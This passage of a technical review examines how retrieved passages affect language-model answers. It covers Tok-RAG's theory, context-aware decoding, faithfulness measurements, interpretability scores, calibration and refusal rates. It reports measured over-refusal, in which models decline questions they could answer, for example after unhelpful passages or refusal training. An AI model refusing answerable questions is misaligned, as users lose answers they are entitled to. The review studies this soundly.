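A model that reads all its passages in one prompt has no explicit weight like w, so researchers have to infer the balance between memory and retrieved text from its output or internal activity.

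### A theory of when passages help

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, try to work out from the mixture itself when passages help and when they mislead. They treat the model as if it were inferring a hidden "concept" *z* behind the text, such as its subject and style. Each concept favours different next words, and the model averages over all of them. The retrieved passages *R* point to one particular concept, *z\**. If *x* is the next token and *t* is the question plus the answer so far, the prediction splits into two parts:

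p(x | R, t) = p(z\* | R, t) · p(x | R, t, z\*) + ∫ p(z | R, t) · p(x | R, t, z) dz

The part with *z\** is the contribution of the passages, and the integral, which covers every other concept, is the contribution of memory.

By Bayes' rule, a concept gains weight if it predicts the passages well. Xu and colleagues write the log of this advantage over *z\** as v(z), and reduce it to a difference between two Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences. KL(P‖Q) measures how badly the distribution Q predicts text that follows P, and is zero if they are identical. If p_R(r) is the distribution of the retrieved passages, then

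v(z) ≈ −[KL(p_R(r) ‖ p(r | z)) − KL(p_R(r) ‖ p(r | z\*))]

Xu and colleagues call KL(p_R(r) ‖ p(r | z)) the benefit. It is large when the passages differ from what the model would predict from its own concepts, so they may contain something new. KL(p_R(r) ‖ p(r | z\*)) is the detriment. It is large when the model predicts the passages badly even after inferring their concept, and Xu and colleagues interpret this as resistance to text that contradicts its stored knowledge. The passages dominate the mixture when the benefit is much larger than the detriment, and memory dominates when the detriment is larger.

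These names assume a lot, because neither quantity depends on the true answer. A false claim can differ from a model's expectations as much as a true one, and would then have as large a "benefit". The difference between the two terms describes the passages' influence, which is a benefit only if the passages are right. Neither term depends on the question either. The derivation treats the probability of the question and the answer so far as a constant, although the proof gives only an upper bound for it.

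A working system can't calculate these divergences directly, so Xu and colleagues propose a test based on two distances:

D = Σ |p(x | R, t) − p_R(x | t)|

M = Σ |p(x | R, t) − p(x | t)|

D is the distance from the output to the retrieved-text distribution, and M is the distance from the output to the model's own distribution without passages. If D is smaller, the benefit supposedly outweighs the detriment, and the system keeps the token that the model chose with passages. If M is smaller, it keeps the token from memory. In the Olympics example,

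D = |0.42 − 0.10| + |0.48 − 0.80| + |0.10 − 0.10| = 0.64

M = |0.42 − 0.70| + |0.48 − 0.20| + |0.10 − 0.10| = 0.56

M is smaller, so the rule replaces "Paris" with "Tokyo", which is wrong.

In an exact mixture like this one, the rule picks the source with more weight, because D is w times the distance between memory and the retrieved text (1.2 here) and M is (1 − w) times that distance. With the same numbers and a false passage, the rule would have recovered a correct answer. The rule can therefore help only if models already tend to give more weight to the correct source.

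Xu and colleagues present the rule as a theorem, but their proof has gaps. They show that D equals M when benefit equals detriment, arguing that memory and the retrieved text must then agree completely. The rule also depends on the converse, that benefit equals detriment when D equals M, but D can equal M when the two sources disagree, as it does for any output halfway between them. They also claim that a lower bound on D, proportional to exp(detriment − benefit) − √(2 × detriment), falls whenever the detriment falls. But with the benefit fixed at 2, lowering the detriment from 1 to 0.5 raises that expression from −1.05 to −0.78. The rule is better treated as a plausible heuristic and judged by its results.

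### The rule in practice

Tok-RAG, the method that Xu and colleagues built on this theory, runs a model with and without passages in parallel. When the two runs produce different next tokens, Tok-RAG picks one, and both runs continue from it.

The method needs an estimate of the retrieved-text distribution, which the model does not output directly. In LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers, attention to the passages reached its main peak at about layer 23. In later layers, the passages' effect on the predicted next word grew rapidly. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model first finds relevant text and then combines it with memory. This is a reasonable reading, but they observed the pattern without intervening in it. They estimate the retrieved-text distribution from attention and word similarity near the turning point between these two stages. They also replace D and M with cosine similarities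 between averaged word embeddings, so the method they tested differs considerably from the one in the theorem.

Tok-RAG nevertheless improved LLaMA-2-7B's answers on three question sets, both when all the passages were irrelevant but highly ranked and when none were.

| Accuracy (%) | All irrelevant: ordinary RAG | All irrelevant: Tok-RAG | None irrelevant: ordinary RAG | None irrelevant: Tok-RAG |
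|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 43.8 | 53.5 | 81.9 | 85.7 |
| WebQuestions | 23.9 | 32.9 | 53.1 | 57.3 |
| SQuAD | 8.6 | 12.8 | 67.2 | 68.1 |

Tok-RAG also beat five other methods that each needed extra training or an extra model. But the comparison table has no score for LLaMA-2-7B without passages, so it does not show how much of the harm Tok-RAG undid. When every passage is irrelevant, discarding them all might have worked as well or better.

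A more direct test of the rule used only cases in which exactly one of the two runs predicted the correct next token. Xu and colleagues report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the rule scores a randomly chosen case where the passages helped above one where they hurt. Guessing gives 50 per cent. LLaMA-2-7B reached 81.9 per cent on Wikipedia text and 70.5 on Natural Questions. On Natural Questions, however, OPT-6.7B reached 57.9 and Mistral-7B 58.5, only slightly above chance and less than two points above the best alternative. The same two models reached 72.3 and 71.5 on ASQA, another set of factual questions.

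All three models date from 2022 or 2023, so evidence from them may not apply to current models. Tok-RAG also needs access to a model's layers, which outside users of commercial models don't have. It used 37 per cent more graphics memory than ordinary RAG and took 15 per cent longer.

### Amplifying the effect of the passages

Context-aware decoding also compares predictions with and without passages, but it always shifts the answer towards the passages. Shi, Han and colleagues designed it for models that give too little weight to the passages (*Trusting Your Evidence*, 2023). For example, when a document listed Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2022, LLaMA still answered that the country had won two World Cups.

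The method works on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For each possible token *y*, with question *q* and context *C*,

new logit = (1 + α) · logit(y | q, C) − α · logit(y | q)

In terms of probabilities, this is

new p(y) ∝ p(y | q, C) × [p(y | q, C) / p(y | q)]^α

The ratio in brackets is above 1 for tokens the context made more likely and below 1 for tokens it made less likely. The setting α controls how strongly the method exaggerates the change, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

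With α = 1, the Olympics example gives 0.42 × 0.42/0.70 = 0.252 for "Tokyo", 0.48 × 0.48/0.20 = 1.152 for "Paris" and 0.10 for "London". Dividing each by their total gives probabilities of about 0.17, 0.77 and 0.07. The probability of "Paris", the correct answer, has risen from 48 to 77 per cent. If the passage had named the wrong city, the same arithmetic would have made the wrong answer more probable. Tok-RAG's rule chose "Tokyo" from the same numbers, and neither method has any information about which city is correct.

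Context-aware decoding amplifies the change that a distracting passage makes to the model's prediction. A passage that leaves the prediction unchanged does no harm, because the ratio of the probabilities with and without the passage is then 1.

The method's published gains include both good and bad effects. With ordinary passages from Natural Questions, it raised the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA from 23.8 to 34.0 per cent. On passages that Longpre and colleagues altered by swapping names, LLaMA's score rose from 9.6 to 37.7 per cent. That test counts the false name as the right answer, so LLaMA gave the false name about four times as often. The scores don't show how many of those false answers replaced true ones.

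FLAN-T5 had already been trained on Natural Questions and used its passages well. Context-aware decoding lowered the larger version's accuracy from 85.5 to 82.5 per cent with ordinary passages, but raised it from 73.0 to 77.1 per cent with altered ones. Recent chat models are probably more like FLAN-T5 than the original LLaMA in this respect, since they often follow a passage even when it is false. They would therefore benefit less from the method and risk a larger drop in accuracy.

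The method suits summarization better, because the task is to follow the source. It raised LLaMA's score from 76.8 to 87.8 on an automatic measure of how consistent summaries are with their source news articles.

The strength of the push toward the retrieved text could vary with the case. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) criticises context-aware decoding for not adjusting this strength and describes a variant that does so using the KL divergence between the predictions with and without context. That divergence measures how much the context changes the prediction, so it would be large both when a passage corrects an error and when it introduces a convincing falsehood.

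### How often answers depart from their passages

The fault that Shi and colleagues wanted to fix is common even when the passages are good. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured it in *RAGTruth* with 17,790 responses from six models. The models answered everyday questions using three retrieved passages per question, wrote summaries of news articles, and described restaurants and bars from tables of data and customer reviews. Human annotators marked every stretch of a response that contradicted the source or had no support in it.

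One question was how to prepare for an ultrasound. According to a passage, 3D scans work best between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The response recommended weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures", and the annotators marked this as a conflict.

At least one such fault appeared in 43.1 per cent of responses. The rate was 29.1 per cent for questions, about 30 per cent for summaries and 68.6 per cent for the business descriptions. In the descriptions, models often misread the data, for instance by treating a blank field as "no". Mistral-7B had faults in 66 per cent of responses and Llama-2-7B in 62 per cent, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each had them in about 14 per cent. Unsupported additions were much more common than contradictions, especially in answers to questions.

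These are rates of responses unfaithful to the source, and some of the marked statements may be true. For example, annotators marked a statement that a restaurant took credit cards if the source did not mention it. Niu and colleagues chose this rule because models often get such details wrong, but they tagged the possibly true statements so that other researchers could leave them out. Two annotators agreed 91.8 per cent of the time on whether a response had a fault.

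Faults increased with source length only in the news summaries, where the average rose from 0.29 per response for the shortest third of articles to 0.44 for the longest. For questions, the average stayed at about 0.5. The models never answered without their passages, so we can't tell from the data which faults retrieval caused or which answers the models already knew.

### Copying from the passage and adding from memory

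Researchers have tried to explain such faults by studying how information moves through a model. Each token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that passes through the layers. Attention heads add information to this state from earlier tokens, including those in the passages. Some heads, called copying heads, tend to make the model repeat the tokens they attend to. Feed-forward layers change the state using only the weights, and earlier research suggests they store much of what the model learned in training.

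*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) gives each attention head an external context score and each feed-forward layer a parametric knowledge score. The external context score is based on the 10 per cent of context tokens that the head attends to most, and measures how similar their average hidden state is to that of the token being written. The parametric knowledge score measures how much the model's provisional next-word prediction differs just before and just after the layer. This score may reflect more than parametric knowledge, since a feed-forward layer may also change the prediction while processing text copied from a passage.

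In Llama-2-7B's responses from RAGTruth, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores when the response was faithful. The late feed-forward layers had higher knowledge scores when the response was unfaithful. This suggests that the model gives unfaithful responses when it uses the passage too little and adds too much from memory. But this is a correlation, and another factor, such as a confusing passage, could affect both the scores and the response.

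Sun, Zang and colleagues replaced the attention pattern of 32 copying heads with random noise and, in a separate test, multiplied the output of five late feed-forward layers by ten. Both changes affected the probability of known faithful responses significantly more than the same changes to neighbouring heads and layers did. This is causal evidence that faithful answers depend on these components. It is weaker evidence about why unfaithful answers normally occur, because a tenfold increase is a drastic change and the test did not count new errors.

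Their proposed remedy comes closer to testing that. When the scores predict a fault, it strengthens the copying heads and weakens the late feed-forward layers, each by a factor of five on RAGTruth. GPT-4o rated the resulting answers somewhat more truthful overall than ordinary ones. But the remedy changes both kinds of component at once, so it is unclear which one caused the improvement.

Models usually find the right text even when they write something unfaithful to it. When Llama-2-7B wrote unfaithful statements, its attention was on the relevant part of the source in 77.5 per cent of cases. Du and colleagues similarly found that models could recite a problem perfectly but fail to solve it. Without the same figure for faithful statements, it's hard to say whether 77.5 per cent is unusually low.

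In one comparison, the model's responses to questions it could answer without documents had higher context scores and lower knowledge scores than its unfaithful responses. All the responses to known questions were faithful, so the difference may have nothing to do with prior knowledge. The comparison therefore can't show whether knowing an answer helps a model use a passage.

### Detecting unfaithful answers

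ReDeEP also detects unfaithful responses by adding up the knowledge scores and subtracting the context scores, with suitable weights. The better of its two versions had an AUC on RAGTruth of 0.75 for Llama-2-7B, 0.82 for Llama-2-13B and 0.75 for Llama-3-8B. The best competing methods reached 0.73, 0.81 and 0.71. These gains are small, and the number of heads and layers used varied with the model and dataset. The best setting for Llama-3-8B used 30 of its 32 feed-forward layers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few late layers cause the problem.

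A detector may not need to look inside the model. Niu and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B to find faults by reading the source and the response. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that were right with the share of faulty responses it caught, was 78.7 per cent. ReDeEP's best F1 scores were between 71 and 76 per cent, though only on responses from Llama models. Sun, Zang and colleagues did not compare ReDeEP with a detector trained this way.

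In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) repeated this kind of training five times. One run failed to produce usable output, and the other four averaged 78.8 per cent. They then tried to repair the flagged answers claim by claim. The model that checked each claim detected 86 per cent of the unsupported ones, but 60 per cent of its warnings were false. As a result, the repairs altered 83.5 per cent of the flagged answers that human annotators had found faultless.

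*LUMINA* (2025) likewise combines signals about context and knowledge, and is tested partly on RAGTruth. From a second dataset, HalluRAG, it uses only questions that the supplied article can answer. Tests like these leave out an important case for unnecessary retrieval, where the passages are useless but the model answers correctly from memory. A detector of unfaithful text would probably flag that answer, and a remedy like the one in *ReDeEP* would push the model back towards the passages.

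### What a model's state reveals before it answers

A system could avoid some errors if it could detect in advance whether the passages were good enough. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, looked for this information in the hidden state of the prompt's last token. They paired each of 2,391 questions with three sets of five documents: one with a gold passage, one without, and one with two passages that gave conflicting answers. They replaced real names with invented ones so that models could not answer from memory.

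They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, to tell the three situations apart. Across 16 models with 90 million to 32 billion parameters, the probe was right 69 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. It usually worked best in the middle layers. A classifier that used only the words in the prompt reached 36 per cent, so vocabulary alone does not explain the probe's accuracy.

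Prompting the models to report missing or conflicting evidence worked much worse than the probe for most of them. The comparison favours the probe, because it was trained on about 5,000 labelled examples and several of the models had no training in following instructions. With the best prompt, gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI reasoning model, matched its probe at 82 per cent.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Huq and colleagues therefore replaced the hidden state in one case with the hidden state from another. For example, they put the state from a case without a gold passage into a case with one. In later layers, the probe's prediction often changed to match the inserted state. This is close to what the replacement alone would produce, since later layers build on the inserted state. The models' written answers also changed, but the inserted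 state carried everything else about the other prompt, including its question, so the change can't be attributed to the information about evidence alone.

A more specific intervention added only the average difference between two kinds of case, such as no gold passage versus a gold passage. This made some models more likely to report missing or conflicting evidence, so the difference has a causal effect on what they write. But none of the 80 test cases had a usable answer, so a model that the intervention had pushed into refusing everything would have looked better on this test.

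On RAGTruth questions, which use real documents, four of the probes classified 84 to 92 per cent of cases correctly without further training, though this task was simpler, with only two categories. Their F1 score averaged over the two categories was only 0.63 to 0.65, so they probably did well on the common category and poorly on the rare one. Accuracy also fell with longer contexts, from 84 to 68 per cent when a Llama-3.2-3B probe trained on contexts of five documents was tested on contexts of 20.

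Because the benchmark uses invented names, the model could not have known an answer that was missing from the documents, so the correct label in those cases was always "refuse". With real names, the model may well know the answer, and a system that refused whenever its passages lacked it would reject questions it could have answered correctly. The system would need a second signal, about what the model remembers. This benchmark does not test for that, because it deliberately removes such knowledge.

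## What retrieved passages do to confidence and refusal

Retrieved passages can change either a model's confidence or its accuracy without changing the other. This matters because confidence is the obvious signal of what a model remembers, and a system could accept confident answers and decline the rest if wrong answers reliably came with low confidence. Retrieved passages also change how often the model itself declines to answer.

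### Measuring confidence

The simplest way to measure confidence is to ask the model for a percentage along with its answer, which gives its stated confidence. Another way is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and count how often the most common answer appears. If 12 of 16 answers are "Paris", the agreement is 0.75. Researchers also use the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, average them over the T tokens the model wrote:

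c = (1/T) Σ p(token t | prompt, earlier tokens)

An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 has a confidence of 0.8.

A model can score high on any of these measures and still be wrong. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, give the example of an exam question about a pregnant woman being tested for Lyme disease. Llama3-8B-Instruct had perfect agreement across different orderings of the answer options, but it chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, over amoxicillin.

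Two scores compare confidence with correctness. Let c be the confidence in an answer, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average of (c − y)². Zero is perfect, and a model that always reports 50 per cent confidence scores 0.25. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, usually ten, and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

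ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a model answers five questions with 90 per cent confidence and five with 60 per cent, and gets three right in each group. Only the 90 per cent group is miscalibrated, by 0.3, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. The Brier score is

(3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9² + 3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.285

If the model reported 60 per cent confidence for all ten answers, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help identify the wrong ones. Studies therefore often also report the AUC, which here means the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

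The Brier score also depends on accuracy. A model that gives every answer the same calibrated confidence p scores p(1 − p), which is 0.24 at 60 per cent accuracy and about 0.03 at 97 per cent. Gold passages that make nearly every answer right will therefore improve the score, even if the model is no better at recognising its mistakes.

### Refusing known questions

In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how retrieved passages affect Qwen2.5-7B's refusals to answer factual questions in Chinese. They sorted the questions into known and unknown by having the model answer each one several times without passages, which is more reliable than a single attempt. The published percentages correspond to 152 known questions and 148 unknown ones.

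The model then answered with either ten passages that lacked the answer, or one gold passage and nine that lacked the answer. Zhou and colleagues call the passages without the answer irrelevant, but they used search and reranking to pick ones that resembled the question, so many were probably distracting passages. These are the results for the known questions.

| Qwen2.5-7B, known questions (%) | Right | Wrong | Refused |
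|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 78.3 | 21.7 | 0 |
| Ten passages without the answer | 14.5 | 50.0 | 35.5 |
| One gold passage and nine others | 98.7 | 1.3 | 0 |

The ten passages raised the over-refusal rate from zero to 35.5 per cent and more than doubled the rate of wrong answers. Overall accuracy, which counts right answers and refusals of unknown questions, fell from 42.7 to 29.0 per cent. Right answers alone fell more sharply, from about 120 to 32 out of 300, but additional credit for refusals offset part of that drop in the overall score. With one gold passage among the ten, overall accuracy was 86.3 per cent and the model refused no questions.

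With ten unhelpful passages, the model refused 35.5 per cent of the known questions and about 37 per cent of the unknown ones, so whether it refused a question was almost unrelated to whether the question was known.

### Answering questions the model had declined

Joren and colleagues found that retrieval made models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1 to 52 per cent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100 to 18.6 per cent. GPT-4o's fell only slightly, from 34.4 to 31.2 per cent.

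The Claude and Gemini figures appear to come from FreshQA, a set of 452 questions, many with answers that change over time. Joren and colleagues do not name the dataset beside the figures, but they report elsewhere that Gemini abstained on every FreshQA question without retrieval. (GPT-4o's 34.4 per cent is not a possible share of 452 questions, so it probably comes from one of the paper's other datasets, which have 500 questions each.) Abstaining is reasonable when a question concerns recent events and the model cannot look them up. The FreshQA passages came from web pages chosen by the dataset's makers, and 77.4 per cent of the questions had sufficient context, so retrieval should greatly reduce abstention on this dataset.

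The figures with retrieval may, however, cover only the questions with insufficient context. Claude answered about 64 per cent of all the FreshQA questions correctly with retrieval, so it can't also have abstained on 52 per cent of them. Both models' abstention rates fit the 102 questions with insufficient context. If the figures cover only those questions, Claude abstained on 52 per cent, answered 33 per cent correctly and got 15 per cent wrong, while Gemini abstained on 19 per cent, answered 41 per cent correctly and got 40 per cent wrong. In that case, both models answered many questions despite insufficient context, and Claude's answers were usually right, while Gemini's were right about half the time.

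*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a Google blog post about the same research, reports that Google's Gemma model gave wrong answers to 10.2 per cent of questions with no context and 66.1 per cent with insufficient context. But the second figure leaves out every question for which retrieval supplied enough information. The remaining questions are probably harder, so the passages probably don't account for the whole increase.

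Joren and colleagues also tested two small models on the same 500 questions with and without passages, each time with the instruction to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. MuSiQue, like HotpotQA, has questions that combine several facts.

| Without passages → with passages (%) | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MuSiQue | 2.8 → 19.6 | 76.4 → 53.6 | 20.8 → 26.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 18.8 → 36.8 | 57.0 → 40.4 | 24.2 → 22.8 |
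| Mistral 7B, MuSiQue | 6.6 → 28.8 | 29.8 → 11.8 | 63.6 → 59.4 |
| Mistral 7B, HotpotQA | 32.0 → 46.6 | 7.6 → 9.2 | 60.4 → 44.2 |

Abstention fell in three of the four tests, but wrong answers increased in only one, Llama on MuSiQue. Even there, right answers increased by almost three times as much. A fall in abstention is evidence of harm only if wrong answers also increase.

### Why refusals rise in one test and fall in another

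Some of the disagreement arises because the models refused at different rates before they were given passages. Without passages, Qwen2.5-7B refused only 2.7 per cent of Zhou and colleagues' questions, which left little room for a decrease, while Gemini refused every FreshQA question, so its rate could not rise. These rates differ partly because of the questions, since models are more likely to answer from memory about settled facts than about changing ones.

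The passages also differed, since Zhou and colleagues' worst result comes from prompts in which no passage held the answer, while most FreshQA questions came with enough information to answer them. The instructions may have mattered too. Joren and colleagues' prompt for the larger models asked for an answer based only on the search results and did not mention abstaining, which probably encouraged the models to answer. Strict instructions can instead lead a model to abstain, as with the model in *In RAG We Trust?* that abstained every time its passages were irrelevant.

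One explanation for both sets of results is that, when a prompt contains passages, the model decides whether to answer mainly by whether they seem to contain the answer, and much less by what it remembers. It would then refuse known questions when the passages look unhelpful and guess at unknown ones when they look promising. The nearly equal refusal rates for known and unknown questions support this, as does a smaller test of five models on 115 questions, for which human annotators had judged whether the context was sufficient. The models abstained on 2 to 11 per cent of the questions with sufficient context and on 50 to 73 per cent of the rest. They still gave wrong answers to 15 to 40 per cent of the questions with insufficient context, so they often misjudged what the passages contained or answered despite judging them insufficient.

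### Confidence and accuracy can move separately

*Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ozaki, Kato and colleagues, 2024) measured the confidence of nine models that could not refuse to answer. The models had to choose one of four options for each of 2,206 questions from MedMCQA, a medical exam set. Confidence was the probability of the chosen option, rescaled so that the four probabilities added up to 1. The prompt contained no passages, one passage explaining the right answer, or three passages taken from unrelated questions.

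The table shows accuracy and average confidence for four of the models when the passages come before the question. The confidence figures combine the published averages for right and wrong answers.

| Accuracy / confidence (%) | No passages | Gold passage | Three unrelated passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 (3.8B) | 52 / 57 | 86 / 96 | 52 / 85 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | 49 / 61 | 89 / 81 | 47 / 59 |
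| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 60 / 63 | 90 / 81 | 46 / 66 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 38 / 40 | 73 / 50 | 32 / 39 |

Unrelated passages left the accuracy of Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, unchanged but raised its confidence by 28 points. The larger Qwen model lost about 15 points of accuracy and became slightly more confident. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that unrelated documents rarely raise confidence, which is true of the smaller Qwen model and Llama 2 but not of Phi-3.5. A gold passage almost doubled Llama 2's accuracy but raised its confidence by only 10 points, leaving it underconfident and worse calibrated.

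Some of the other results are unusable. Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy fell from 59 to 21 per cent with every kind of passage, including the gold one, which suggests that the model could not handle the prompt format. The published confidence figures with passages for a second dataset, PubMedQA, are identical to those for MedMCQA. Some of the accompanying uncertainty figures are also impossibly high for questions with three options, so the duplication is almost certainly a copying error.

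Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, examined the stated confidence of four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each given three passages from Wikipedia. Averaged over four sets of questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and the retriever. It varied widely with the kind of question, from 0.17–0.27 on StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions, to 0.57–0.76 on Bamboogle, whose questions combine two facts. Lucky guesses probably explain part of this gap. A model that always reports 90 per cent confidence has an ECE of 0.4 if it guesses yes or no and is right half the time, but 0.8 if it is right a tenth of the time.

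These averages have no baseline without passages, so they do not show how much of the poor calibration came from retrieval. Liu and colleagues provide better evidence from a controlled test on two of the models, in which they first supplied only a gold passage, then added two passages that were false, related but unhelpful, or unrelated. False passages damaged calibration most. The models stayed about as confident as they had been with the gold passage alone, even though the passages now contradicted each other. Unhelpful passages, whether or not they were related to the question, raised average confidence and made confidence a worse guide to which answers were right. With unrelated passages, the AUC fell by 8.6 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and by 15.7 per cent for a reasoning model built on it. The models may have treated more text as stronger evidence.

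Using a different measure can reverse the result. Zhou and colleagues calculated Brier scores for a Llama model on English questions and for Qwen on Chinese ones.

| Brier score (lower is better) | No passages | Ten without the answer | One gold and nine others |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, agreement | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 |
| English, stated confidence | 0.445 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Chinese, agreement | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 |
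| Chinese, stated confidence | 0.477 | 0.441 | 0.119 |

On the English questions, adding ten unhelpful passages worsened the score when confidence was measured by agreement, but greatly improved it when the model stated its confidence. The stated-confidence score had a lot of room to improve, because without passages it was 0.445, worse than always reporting 50 per cent. Those figures come from a prompt that asked for one answer and its confidence together. With three other prompts, the unhelpful passages also improved the score, but by less. The scores leave out refusals, so the answers with and without passages may also come from different questions. If a model refused the questions it was least sure of, it would be easier to score well on the rest.

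Zhou and colleagues describe the models as extremely well calibrated when a gold passage is present. The scores based on agreement are low, but a model that was right 97 per cent of the time and equally confident in every answer would also score about 0.03. The gold passage clearly made the answers more accurate, but it may not have made the models better at noticing their errors.

### Answers that change with the wording

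Sampling many answers to one prompt keeps the passages fixed, but a user who rephrases a question may get different passages and therefore a different answer. Ganesh and colleagues measured this with multiple-choice tests built from Wikipedia, automatic paraphrases of the questions, and BM25 as the retriever. They called an answer consistent if two randomly chosen wordings had at least a 0.8 probability of producing the same choice. If the wordings produce only two different choices, about nine in ten wordings have to agree.

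Retrieval increased the number of consistently right answers. It also turned many consistent errors into answers that changed when the question was reworded, while a smaller number of unstable answers became consistent errors. Rewording was much more likely to change the retrieved documents for questions with unstable answers than for the others. BM25 matches words, so a paraphrase could change what it finds, and an embedding retriever might be steadier. But the link between changing documents and changing answers is only a correlation. Nobody checked that the paraphrases kept the meaning of the original questions, so some of the changed answers may have been appropriate. The models were also old, with Llama 3 8B among the newest.

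An unstable answer is in one way better than a consistent error, because a system can detect it by rewording the question and searching again. Sampling repeatedly with the same passages would not reveal the instability. Someone who asks only once gets an answer that depends partly on how they phrased the question.

Ganesh and colleagues also tested four uncertainty scores used to detect hallucinations, this time without retrieval. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, none of the scores differed significantly between right and wrong answers, but all four differed between consistent and unstable ones. On a medical test where models mostly guessed, three of the four separated right answers from wrong ones. Uncertainty is therefore better for detecting guesses than for detecting wrong answers that a model gives consistently. If retrieval makes a consistent wrong answer unstable,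 the error may become easier to catch.

### Training models to decline

One remedy for guessing is R-tuning, in which developers find the questions a model gets wrong and train it to answer them with "I don't know". Zhou and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-7B and then gave it the ten unhelpful passages. Overall accuracy rose from 29.0 to 45.7 per cent, but over-refusal also rose, from 35.5 to 67.8 per cent. The whole improvement came from refusing more unknown questions, as the number of right answers fell from 32 to 25.

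Training on examples that contained passages worked better. In one version, none of the passages contained the answer, and the model was trained to answer from memory if it could and decline otherwise. With the ten unhelpful passages, its overall accuracy was 62.0 per cent. It now refused questions it could not answer from memory more often than those it could (58 per cent against 27 per cent).

When given a gold passage, this model refused 23 per cent of the questions and answered only about 64 per cent correctly, compared with 86 per cent before the training. Its published overall accuracy of 78.7 per cent reflects little of this loss because Zhou and colleagues kept the original labels. Refusing a question the model could not answer from memory therefore still counted as correct, even when the answer was in the prompt.

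Another version was trained on a mix of gold and unhelpful passages and was always rewarded for giving the answer. It answered 43.0 per cent of the questions correctly with ten unhelpful passages and 44.0 per cent with none, so it had learned to ignore them. But it never refused, so all its other answers were wrong.

Training a model to refuse can make it refuse less often. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples from MuSiQue, with a fifth of the answers changed to "I don't know". When the model was given retrieved passages, its abstention rate fell from 11.8 per cent before training to about 2 per cent or less afterwards, and its rate of wrong answers rose from 59.4 to about 75 per cent. The other four-fifths of the examples trained the model to answer, presumably often on questions it could not have answered reliably. The results were almost the same whether the changed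 examples were chosen at random or from questions with insufficient context.

Zhang and colleagues adjust the reward to the model's confidence and to how often it can answer the question. During training, the model responds to each question several times. A response that gives an answer receives

reward = 2y − 1 − 0.5 × (c − y)²

so a wrong answer scores −1.41 at 90 per cent confidence and −1.05 at 30 per cent. The reward for declining depends on the other responses to the same question. Suppose that six of eight responses give an answer and two decline. If five of the six answers are right, the model can probably answer the question, and declining scores −0.44. If five are wrong, declining scores +0.44. (These values come from the probability, given the six results, that the model's true accuracy on the question is below one half.)

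The method addresses a problem that Zhang and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B, which declined some questions that it answered correctly in most of its other attempts. The training lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) by 30.8 per cent across two models and three datasets. The reward depends only on whether an answer matches the reference, so it treats answers recalled from memory the same as answers copied from a passage.

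Liu and colleagues instead train models to state better confidence levels. Under their rules, the model should ignore irrelevant passages and rely on its own knowledge if no passage helps or if the passages contradict each other. The rule about contradictions is debatable, because one of the passages may contain a correction that the model needs. For each training question, the model writes several responses, judging each passage before giving an answer and a confidence level. The researchers keep the responses with correct passage judgments and the best Brier scores, then train the model on about 2,000 of them.

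| Average over four models | ECE |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.405 |
| Training on answers and confidence levels only | 0.406 |
| Rules in the prompt, no training | 0.350 |
| Rules and full training | 0.296 |

About half of the improvement came from putting the rules in the prompt, which takes very little work. Training on the confidence levels without the passage judgments did not help on average. The full method also reduced calibration error with passages from an ordinary retriever, though its training passages came mostly from another language model. Average accuracy held steady or improved in three of the four models. Liu and colleagues did not test larger models. They cite earlier work that treats an ECE above 0.25 as unsatisfactory, and the trained models are still above that on average.

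### Selective answering

A system can also leave the model as it is and decide afterwards which answers to show. The simplest method is to withhold every answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. Zhou and colleagues found that, with ten unhelpful passages, this method gave the untrained Qwen model an overall accuracy of 43.7 per cent, but the system refused 77 per cent of the known questions because the passages had lowered the model's confidence on them.

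Their remedy has two stages and measures uncertainty both with and without the passages. Low uncertainty without them suggests that the model already knows the answer. The change in uncertainty when they are added,

ΔU = U(with passages) − U(without passages),

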